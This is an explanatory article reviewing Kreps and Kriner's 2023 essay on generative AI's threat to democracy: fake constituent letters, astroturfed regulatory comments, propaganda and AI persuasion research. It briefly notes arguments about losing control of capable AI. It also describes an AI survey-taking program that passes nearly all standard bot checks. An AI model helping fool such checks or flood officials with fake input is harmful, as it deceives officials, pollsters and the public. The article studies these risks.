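# Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner's Essay "How AI Threatens Democracy" (2023)

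## What the essay argues and where it came from

*How AI Threatens Democracy* is an essay by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University. The *Journal of Democracy*, an American quarterly, published it in October 2023 (vol. 34, no. 4, pp. 122–131). Kreps directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, and Kriner holds a chair in American institutions. They argue that generative AI threatens representation, accountability and trust, all of which democracy depends on.

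Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Most people first encountered it in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, less than a year before the essay came out. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how likely each word is to come next, and that writes by picking one word after another. It picks partly by chance, so the same request can produce a different letter each time. This matters for the essay's argument because varied letters are harder to spot than identical ones.

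Kreps and Kriner use representation and accountability fairly narrowly. Representation means that officials learn what citizens want and respond to it. They take this idea from the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that democracy requires a government to keep responding to its citizens' preferences. Accountability means that voters learn what officials did and reward or punish them at elections. Both depend on information passing between citizens and officials, and Kreps and Kriner think generative AI could degrade that information in both directions.

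### From cheap text to polarization

The essay's argument starts from the effort it used to take to write to a legislator. Kreps and Kriner had explained why that effort matters in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a March 2023 article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Officials can judge how much a writer cares by the effort a letter took. Most citizens know little about any given policy, so legislators have good reason to listen most closely to the few who hold strong views, and the mail is one place to find them. With a language model, one person can send thousands of different letters on any side of any issue without that effort, so officials can no longer learn much from the number they receive.

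Federal agencies have the same problem with notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's written comments before adopting it. Astroturfing, or faking grassroots support by hiding who organises it, goes back at least to the 1950s in American politics. Organisers of mass campaigns could give themselves away by sending the same text over and over, but a language model can word each comment differently.

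Officials can mistake fake messages for real ones and misjudge what their constituents want. They can also become suspicious and discount all their mail, which hurts the constituents who really did write. The Brookings article describes this danger more clearly. In it, Kreps and Kriner expected that legislators would have to rely more on polls and town meetings.

Voters need to know what their representatives have done. In 2016, Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media to influence the presidential election, but small grammatical errors, such as a missing article, gave away some of their posts. ChatGPT can write fluent English for anyone, without such errors. Kreps and Kriner expect this ability to be combined with microtargeting, which uses data about small groups or individuals to tailor political messages to them, producing a steady stream of falsehoods fitted to their readers.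 In the worst case, voters would be so wrong about what officials have done that elections would no longer reward or punish them for their actual conduct.

The damage to officials and the damage to voters both weaken trust. Readers who cannot tell real from fake can reasonably protect themselves by believing nothing, which Kreps and Kriner call nihilism. Some people would then stop following politics. The rest would rely more on party loyalty to decide what to believe, which would deepen polarization and put more strain on institutions. Distrust of the media would also increase distrust of government, since the two are closely linked.

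The argument about electoral accountability depends on false stories changing what voters believe. But in their pages on trust, Kreps and Kriner grant that political persuasion is difficult, that people's views are fairly fixed, and that misinformation will not necessarily change minds even when readers find it plausible. A defender could reply that a committed partisan may still be wrong about how a senator voted on an obscure bill. Kreps and Kriner do not make that reply, and without it this argument looks weaker than the other two. The argument about trust avoids the problem because it requires only that people who know fakes are common stop believing things that are true, even if they don't believe any particular lie.

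### What is happening and what could happen

Kreps and Kriner describe the potential consequences for democracy as "immediate and severe", though some of the essay's claims may not be about the present.

People were already using ChatGPT to fill entire spam sites and post fake reviews, and one job advertisement was for an "AI editor" who could produce 200 to 250 articles a week. Researchers had found AI-written propaganda as believable as propaganda written by people. In Kreps and Kriner's 2020 experiment, state legislators answered machine-written letters almost as often as human-written ones. Trust in the media and government was already low.

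The essay presents the political harms almost entirely as possibilities. The balance of mail "may be" misleading. A malicious actor "could" skew what legislators think their constituents care about, and a flood of comments "could" make it nearly impossible for agencies to learn what the public prefers. Microtargeted propaganda "could" revolutionize disinformation, and people "might" not know what to believe. The large campaigns the essay describes, the Russian one of 2016 and a wave of fake comments to a federal agency in 2017, both relied on older methods. It does not describe anyone using generative AI to mislead a legislature, an agency or an electorate, except in the experiment, where researchers were the senders.

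The thesis of "How AI Threatens Democracy" is a forecast, and it rests mostly on showing what the technology can do. That is understandable in an essay written when ChatGPT was months old. For the forecast to come true, someone also has to use the technology to run influence campaigns, and officials and voters have to lack better sources of information to weigh against them.

### The larger risk it sets aside

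Before turning to democracy, Kreps and Kriner set aside several other worries about AI. They expect the question of students using chatbots as a shortcut to settle itself. They think the effect on jobs will be hard to measure, because losses in one place may come with gains in another. They give two sentences to the fear that AI might destroy humanity, which they call "neither plausibly imminent, nor necessarily plausible". Their one example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates everything in its way. This, they write, is not on the verge of becoming reality. They offer no further argument, and the example gives their view little support, because one can find the paperclip story fanciful and still worry about losing control of a very capable system.

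Other contributors to the same issue worried about that. The essay was one of six in a symposium that the journal announced under the title *Will AI End Democracy?* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that superhuman AI could emerge within a few years and that nobody yet knew how to guarantee its safety. He considered even the tiniest chance of human extinction unacceptable, and added that if a few people controlled such systems, their power would contradict the principle of democracy. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned in *The Danger of Runaway AI* (2023) of extreme harm within five to twenty years, possibly with little notice, and wanted governments to license the developers of the most advanced systems.

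This disagreement does little damage to Kreps and Kriner's thesis, because their argument doesn't require extinction to be unlikely, and fake letters would be a nuisance to legislators either way. The dispute is over which danger deserves attention first. The two camps overlap a little. Bengio imagines armies of AI "trolls" that study the online presence of the people they want to influence and then persuade them. This is the microtargeting the essay describes, done by a more capable machine.

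### Forerunners

The idea was already circulating by 15 January 2023, when the New York Times published *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, by Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Kreps and Kriner cite it in their opening paragraph for the fear of "mass, phony inputs". Sanders and Schneier did mention automatic comments and letters, but regarded these as only the beginning. They mainly feared that an AI system could use knowledge of political networks to work out which member of Congress has the most leverage over, say, corporate taxation, which undecided committee members to approach, and which pressure group influences them. It could then write the right message for each of them. Sanders and Schneier called this lobbying, and expected it mainly to help those who already have money and access. Kreps and Kriner kept the concern about mass messages but left out the targeting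 of legislators. This made their claim easier to test, since a researcher can count replies to letters, but it omitted the version of the threat that would be hardest to notice.

Their Brookings article of March 2023 is close to a first draft of the section on representation. It describes the experiment and how the written word is becoming a weaker signal, but only touches on misinformation campaigns. It also says ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of launch, while the essay gives one month. The worry about trust appears in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (2023), slides that Kreps prepared in May for the White House's science advisers. She warns that because people cannot tell human text from AI text, they may come to believe everything, "or worse, nothing at all".

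Kreps was also studying the benefits of AI at the time. Two days before the date on those slides, she gave a seminar at Stanford, *The Promise and Perils of AI-Mediated Political Communication* (2023), the first part of which was about whether people working with AI could make legislators more responsive. That June, she and Maurice Jakesch published a study, summarised in The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*, which found that AI could raise constituents' trust by making replies to them more personal. The essay covers these benefits only in a few sentences at the end, about legislators using AI to spot inauthentic messages and sort their constituents' concerns.

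### What Kreps has said since

Kreps returned to these questions several times in 2026, speaking only for herself. Her position on trust has hardly changed. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), published on 9 September, reports her view that constant vigilance becomes "tiring" and leads people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. The essay expressed the same fear in almost the same words. Her point that checking wears people down is new, and it is awkward for the advice she and Kriner gave in 2023, which was to "trust but verify" and cross-check anything dubious as standard practice.

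Kreps also told Axios that distrust of AI is the one thing the right and left seem to agree on. The essay had predicted that people would fall back on their own party. Both can be true, since partisans who share a dislike of AI may still disagree about which videos are fake. But a shared dislike gives politicians a reason to limit their use of AI, which the essay did not consider. Kreps said that Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, had run an unnecessary risk by putting an AI-generated version of his opponent in an advertisement.

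She is pessimistic about the pace of lawmaking. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (17 April 2026), she said that legislators who write rules for deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, audio or video of real people, will find themselves "addressing yesterday's problems".

Kreps's general outlook has changed more. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Progress Network's *Why AI and Drones Won't Bring the Apocalypse*, she said that she had long been "such a doomer" about drones, nuclear weapons and AI, until she looked back and realised that none of the predictions of doom, including her own, had come true. She gave two possible reasons: warnings may put people on their guard, and bad actors often have easier ways of getting what they want. She did not mention the 2023 essay, and most of her examples were military, so it would be a stretch to call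 this a retraction. Still, both reasons apply to fake letters at least as well as to military drones. She was as dismissive of paperclip scenarios as she had been three years earlier.

Kreps's next book, *Harnessing Disruption*, builds on the same thought. It describes a cycle in which a technology emerges, people warn about it, crises hit, and responses eventually take shape, sometimes in time, as with nuclear arms control, and sometimes too late, as with social media. The Portobello Bookshop lists the hardback for 5 January 2027 and says the book offers "cautious optimism". Schneier has shifted his emphasis in a similar way. In Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026), he grants that AI can serve surveillance, control and propaganda, but adds that people can also use it to resist them.

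### Who has taken up the essay

Researchers have mostly taken up the essay's argument about representation, especially its experiment. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) cited the experiment within weeks as evidence that AI puts democratic systems at risk, and *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) builds on it to study how generative AI affects political attitudes and behaviour more broadly. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) cites Kreps and Kriner among those who warn of lost democratic control, then turns to a danger the essay leaves out, journalists' own reliance on AI. The worry about elections has been disputed the most. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that social, cultural and personal factors influence how people vote more than AI-generated content does, and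 Jackson and Woolley reconsidered the dangers in the *Journal of Democracy* itself in 2025. David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) applies a similar worry about trust to referendums and citizens' initiatives.

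## Fake letters to legislators and fake comments to agencies

Officials can judge how much people care about an issue from the letters they receive, because letters take effort to write. Email and ready-made templates had weakened this signal long before ChatGPT, since an advocacy group could supply the text and a supporter only had to add a name. But staff who see the same paragraph in hundreds of letters know that an organisation is behind them and can discount them. Letters from a language model lack this clue. Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, quotes Kreps saying that the move from letters to email was arguably a lot bigger than the move from templates to GPT-3, and that democratic institutions would adapt again.

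### The experiment on state legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner ran a field experiment, which studies people in a real setting without their knowledge. Cornell undergraduates wrote advocacy letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner then gave GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, twelve of these letters as examples, one from the left and one from the right on each issue. GPT-3 produced 100 new letters for each side of each issue, or 1,200 in all.

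According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023), the researchers first phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email they received, so that they could send their own letters at a pace that would not trigger spam filters. They made up senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. A program then sent an email every other day, some written by students and some by GPT-3, for a total of 32,398 emails to a little over 7,100 legislators. The essay rounds these totals up to about 35,000 and 7,200.

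Offices replied to 17.3% of the letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, so GPT-3's letters were about 11% less likely to get a reply. If equal numbers of each were sent, the students' letters got roughly 2,800 replies and GPT-3's roughly 2,500. The difference was small, but too large to attribute to chance.

The results varied by issue. Reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health care. On education, GPT-3 did slightly better than the students, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, though Kreps and Kriner have published two figures for the size of that gap. The essay puts it at 2%, while their Brookings article puts it at about 4% and gives 2% as the gap across all six issues. The Brookings figures are consistent, since a gap of 4 points on half the issues and about zero on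 the rest averages 2. A gap of 2 points on half the issues would average 1, which does not match the totals, so the essay probably gives the overall figure by mistake. If offices also answered about 17% of human letters on those three issues, a 4-point gap means GPT-3's reply rate there was nearly a quarter lower than the students'.

### What a reply shows

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would not answer a plainly robotic message, so they treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible. They borrowed the method from research on discrimination, in which researchers write to officials under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names and compare how often they get an answer. In that research the reply itself matters, because a constituent who gets no answer has received worse service. The Cornell experiment instead uses the reply to infer what the office believed, which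 is less reliable.

In one exchange, GPT-3 wrote a letter supporting gun rights from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. The legislator wrote back agreeing about the Second Amendment, but said that the name was confusing and asked to meet in person. The experiment counted this letter as a success, even though the legislator had noticed something odd. Other legislators seem to have believed the letters they received. One thanked "Margaret", supposedly a fifteen-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, for urging support for reproductive rights.

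More than four in five letters got no reply, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Some offices may have spotted a fake and others may have been busy, but the lack of a reply doesn't show which.

The human-written letters did not come from constituents either. Students wrote them, and a program sent them to legislators across the country. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of astroturfing. It cannot show how well an office distinguishes its own voters from strangers, because an office that checked names against the district would have ignored both kinds of letter equally. Some legislators told the researchers afterwards that they did this, since their districts were small enough for an unfamiliar name to stand out.

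The experiment differs most from the essay's scenario in the volume of messages. Kreps and Kriner fear that thousands of messages will give a legislator a false picture of the district. In the experiment, each legislator got about five, spaced out to avoid looking like a flood, and nobody measured what the legislators thought their constituents wanted before or after. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a group that campaigns for open government, told Gothamist that email was a limited place to look because legislators spend more time reaching people on social media.

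A repeat of the experiment today would probably find a smaller gap in replies, or none. GPT-3 is very old by now, and a current model would not describe Rebecca as a father. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, pointed out that someone with bad intentions could also take real names from a voter or marketing database, which would defeat the check for strange names.

Schiff and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that legislators "largely cannot distinguish" machine-written messages from human ones. That claim goes further than Kreps and Kriner's finding, which was that offices answered GPT-3's letters almost as often as a student's. The quality of the writing therefore does little to protect offices from fake letters. The experiment doesn't show whether a flood of such letters would change how any legislator votes.

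### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

Federal agencies are an easier target than legislators in one respect, because the notice-and-comment process requires them to invite input from everyone. Congress writes laws in broad terms and leaves agencies to settle details such as how much of a pollutant is safe. Agency officials are not elected, and Kreps and Kriner value notice and comment because it gives the officials' decisions some democratic legitimacy. They concede that the businesses with the most at stake have always written a large share of the comments.

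Kreps and Kriner's example is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. According to the essay, bots sent more than eight million comments in favour of repeal, but the bots' attempt failed because more than 90% of the comments were not unique. Kreps and Kriner argue that a language model would remove that weakness.

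The New York Attorney General investigated the comments and published a report in May 2021. Its findings, as Arbel (2021) reports them in *New York Attorney General*, differ from the essay's account. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes, all supporting repeal. But a 19-year-old student in California sent 7.7 million supporting net neutrality, and an unidentified source sent another 1.6 million, so a slight majority of the fake comments opposed repeal. The essay omits the fake comments supporting net neutrality, although Kreps and Kriner had mentioned the student in their Brookings article seven months earlier.

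"Bots" is also a poor description of the industry's campaign. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to offer gift cards and other prizes to people who agreed to send a comment. Instead, they made up the comments and signed them with real consumers' names without permission. One firm claimed to have recruited more than 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from stolen data posted online the year before and recycled most of the rest from an earlier campaign. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

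The automated software described in the report belonged to the student. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, blames bots for more than a million comments in favour of repeal, and Blackwood wrote in an article for Cornell that language models produced millions of comments in 2017. The Attorney General's findings don't support either claim.

The industry's campaign cost about 50 cents per fake comment, and the student's must have cost far less. Price did not hold anyone back in 2017, so cheaper text would not have changed much. Varied text would have made more difference, because repetition exposed the campaigns so quickly. Even then, investigators could still have detected the stolen names by asking the people named whether they had written, or by matching the list against the data breach.

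The essay also calls the attempt "unsuccessful", but that is not clear. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, more than three years before the Attorney General's report. According to the industry's internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal. But the chairman had proposed the repeal himself before the public commented on it, and he would very likely have gone ahead without the fake comments.

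### Counting comments and weighing them

A good objection to the worry about fake comments is that agencies must respond to the substance of comments, not count them as votes. A million messages saying "repeal it" make only one argument. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* makes a similar point, that more comments do not necessarily lead to better rules. Courts also look at substance, so one comment with a strong objection can have more effect than a large number of repetitive ones. In June 2024, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court blocked a federal air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to properly answer an objection that commenters had raised.

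The day after that ruling, the Court overturned *Chevron* deference, as Kreps and Kriner had said it might. Under this doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what such a law means. Agencies therefore have less freedom to shape policy, so fake comments can influence less. But agencies still make many decisions that Congress has clearly given them.

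Agencies would be wrong to rely on comment totals even if language models did not exist. In 2026 it emerged that the count on Regulations.gov, the federal website for comments, could be inflated without any AI.

The objection does not rule out every danger. *Robotic rulemaking* grants that personal stories in comments sometimes alert an agency to a problem it had not anticipated, and considers what happens if regulators change a rule because of something convincing but made up. A fabricated account of how a rule would ruin a small clinic is an argument, so an agency has to take it seriously, and a language model can write it as easily as a slogan. Kreps and Kriner worry that agencies will misjudge how many people hold a view, but invented evidence looks like the more serious threat to a federal agency.

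### The South Coast air district

The number of comments matters more when politicians make the decision. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, and its board consists of elected and appointed members. In June 2025 the board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to discourage new gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance, and electric models would have had to make up 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

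Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times later traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid. Government Technology reprinted the newspaper's story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

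The district's staff were also suspicious, because several messages under different people's names had come from one CiviClick address, and another thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had written and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who also said they had not written. These answers are good evidence that some of the emails were fake. They are almost no help in estimating what share were fake, because 97% of the people the district contacted did not respond, and those who did may not be typical. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

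The South Coast campaign is the closest thing to a real test of the essay's fear, but it may not have involved generative AI. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline above the reprint. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. He says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region and that this produced 20,000 messages. The Sierra Club doesn't believe him. If he is right about the AI and the three people are right that they never wrote, then people's real names were put on messages they had not seen, as in 2017.

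It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence. Klink claimed in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an incentive to say that in an advertisement. The board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, the local US Attorney had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue on both sides. But one member changing sides would have tied the vote, so even a modest influence could have mattered.

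No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in March 2026. That month, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to open one. An investigation could establish who consented to what, which matters more than whether AI wrote the messages.

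Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments that regulators received in their names, during a campaign run through a CiviClick competitor called Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails in favour of a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents had no idea what they were talking about. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. Kreps and Kriner predicted that fake constituent mail would deceive officials, as it did here, though again nobody has shown that a language model wrote the emails. By June 2026, some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

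### Polls and ballot initiatives

Kreps and Kriner suggest that officials who can't trust their mail can turn to polls, which they describe as mostly immune to AI "at least for now". That was a fair description in 2023, but later research has cast doubt on it. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that takes online surveys and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), published in the journal PNAS. The program answers as a made-up person, keeps track of its earlier answers, and writes at a level that fits that person's education. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks that pollsters use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the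 2024 presidential election.

That last result depends on the race being nearly tied. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is only 15 people, and shifting a lopsided result would take far more fakes. Westwood also showed what such a program could do, but did not find that anyone had used one to corrupt a poll. The danger is greatest for online polls that anyone can join, often for a small payment, which gives even people with no interest in politics a reason to send bots. Polls that choose addresses at random and invite people by post are much better protected because nobody can sign up a bot, although a person who accepts can still let a chatbot fill in the answers. State legislators have the most reason to look for an alternative to their mail, but few can afford a good poll of this kind for their own district, so they are likely to end up with the polls that are easiest to fake.

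In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman extends the worry beyond officials to citizens' initiatives, in which people who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law. Organising one has always required lawyers to draft the text and many people to campaign for it. Altman argues that AI can now do much of the drafting, help mobilise supporters and tailor the persuasion to each voter, so initiatives will become cheaper and more frequent. He sees a benefit in this, because initiatives serve as a safety valve when governments ignore the public. But he fears that they will lose legitimacy if they no longer require citizens to deliberate and organise.

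The argument about letters also applies to ballot initiatives, except that the effort involved is running a whole campaign rather than writing a letter. Initiatives are better protected than comments to regulators, though. Officials commonly check signatures against the list of registered voters, and even if fake support put a proposal on the ballot, the proposal would still need a majority of real votes to pass.

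## False information for voters and the loss of trust

Kreps and Kriner fear that false stories will mislead voters about their officials. They start from the Russian campaign of 2016, which the Senate Intelligence Committee described as an attempt to deceive tens of millions of social media users. They think clumsy English may have limited that campaign's impact, and a language model removes this flaw.

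### How much the bad English mattered

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a study the essay cites, gives some reason to doubt that the English mattered much. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three propaganda pieces on other subjects as style examples, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border.

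Of people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. Kreps and Kriner, who relied on a 2023 draft, wrote that AI propaganda was "just as believable" as the human kind, which slightly overstates these results. But two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point, and once a person discarded them, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. When a person also improved the instructions and picked the best of every three versions, agreement rose to 52.7%, higher than for the originals.

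The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only about half of readers thought they were well written. The articles still nearly doubled the share of people who agreed with their claims. Bad English probably did more to help investigators find the Russian accounts than to put readers off, so fluent text would mainly help propagandists avoid detection.

Another, simpler explanation for the limited impact in 2016 is that people were exposed to relatively little content from foreign influence accounts, and better grammar would not have changed that. Reason (2023), an American magazine, described a study in *Nature Communications* that identified 786,634 Twitter posts from such accounts between April and November of that year. Survey respondents were exposed to far more content from American news media and politicians.

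### False beliefs and party loyalty

The essay also cites an earlier study by Kreps that seems to point the other way. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage ran three experiments with GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor. In the first, people read either a New York Times story about North Korea or a version that GPT-2 had written from a short prompt, with about 125 readers per version in the opening round. According to Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of an article by Kreps and McCain, 83% found the real story credible, and 72% of one group found GPT-2's version credible. In the second, partisanship affected how credible a story seemed, and the third compared models of different sizes. Readers could rarely tell AI text from human text, but reading the AI text did little to change their views on policy.

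The two studies are compatible because Goldstein and colleagues measured whether readers accepted a claim, while Kreps and colleagues measured what policy readers wanted. Someone can come to believe that Saudi Arabia is helping to pay for the wall without changing their opinion of it.

This distinction helps reconcile Kreps and Kriner's claim that political persuasion is difficult with their fear that false stories will mislead voters. Their argument depends on voters having false beliefs about what officials did, and such beliefs seem fairly easy to create. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Chatbots that argued for the theory raised belief in it substantially, and chatbots that argued against it lowered belief. However,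 a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and the people a chatbot had misled hardly changed what they wrote in mock social media posts.

But a false belief harms accountability only if it changes a vote. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite research showing that fact-checking reliably corrects false beliefs but has a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. So false stories may not change many votes either. The danger is probably greatest where voters can't rely much on party loyalty, such as in primaries and nonpartisan local elections. None of these experiments tested a false story about how a representative had voted, which is the case the essay is really about.

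### Why more misinformation may not find more readers

Other critics doubt that the false stories would reach many voters. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that supply hardly matters. False stories are already free and plentiful, and most go unnoticed. A small group of very active users, typically people who distrust institutions or are strongly partisan, accounts for most of their readership and can already find all it wants. Most other people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would not see false stories even if AI made them better written. AI also doesn't give people more time to read. Because reliable news is much more common, Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip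 the balance toward misinformation.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023). They grant that AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce, but say that the difficulty has always been distributing it. The fake comments on net neutrality support their view that production wasn't the difficulty, since text was already cheap enough in 2017 for a teenager to send millions of comments.

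At least one propaganda campaign has used AI as Kreps and Kriner predicted. *Generative propaganda* examines DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign, before and after it adopted AI tools. The tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Whether that makes the campaign more dangerous depends on how many people read the extra articles.

Microtargeting, which was supposed to get the right falsehood to the right person, was one of the essay's two reasons for expecting AI campaigns to be "far more effective" than the Russian one. That reason has not held up well. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that all four kinds of AI persuasion they compared changed attitudes, but messages tailored to the reader were little more persuasive than a single generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 language models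 on more than 42,000 people in Britain. According to Simon's (2026) summary of the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, packing an argument with facts made it more persuasive, while personalising it had little effect.

The sceptics' case has gaps, some of which they admit. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they cannot rule out worse effects elsewhere. They also treat misinformation as something people come across and read. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered chatbots that might befriend people online and then mislead them, but called the idea "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it further. Three years later, researchers find the largest effects in conversations with AI.

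### Persuasion by conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how well AI systems and people persuade in text chats about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved them about 14 points more than a nonpolitical chat did. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved them about 8 points, and professional canvassers about 7. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a nonpolitical chat, a chat with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and a chat with a canvasser by about 7 pence.

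The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants who received more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is bad for accountability, because a campaign that lies can make as many claims as it likes and lose little credibility.

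However, among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A short-lived effect may still be enough for a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election.

Simon's reply to such results is that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Researchers can pay participants to sit through a political argument, but campaigns mostly can't. The best evidence for his view is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted their views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive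 conversation, which shifted their views by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an argument.

That seems right for people who use a chatbot to plan dinner or fix a spreadsheet. But a campaign can start the conversation itself, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way conversations. Most people may ignore them. One estimate that Simon cites includes the cost of reaching people, and puts AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. This would be a useful but limited gain for a campaign, which could persuade between a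 third more voters and twice as many for the same money.

Kreps and Kriner worried about a stream of articles and posts, so these results do not directly confirm their fear. But they do not show that written messages are weak either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which means the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. Argyle and colleagues found that interaction added little to a generic message. Mass-produced text can evidently persuade people who read it carefully, but participants in these experiments had reason to do so, unlike someone scrolling past a post on Facebook.

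### The elections of 2024 and 2026

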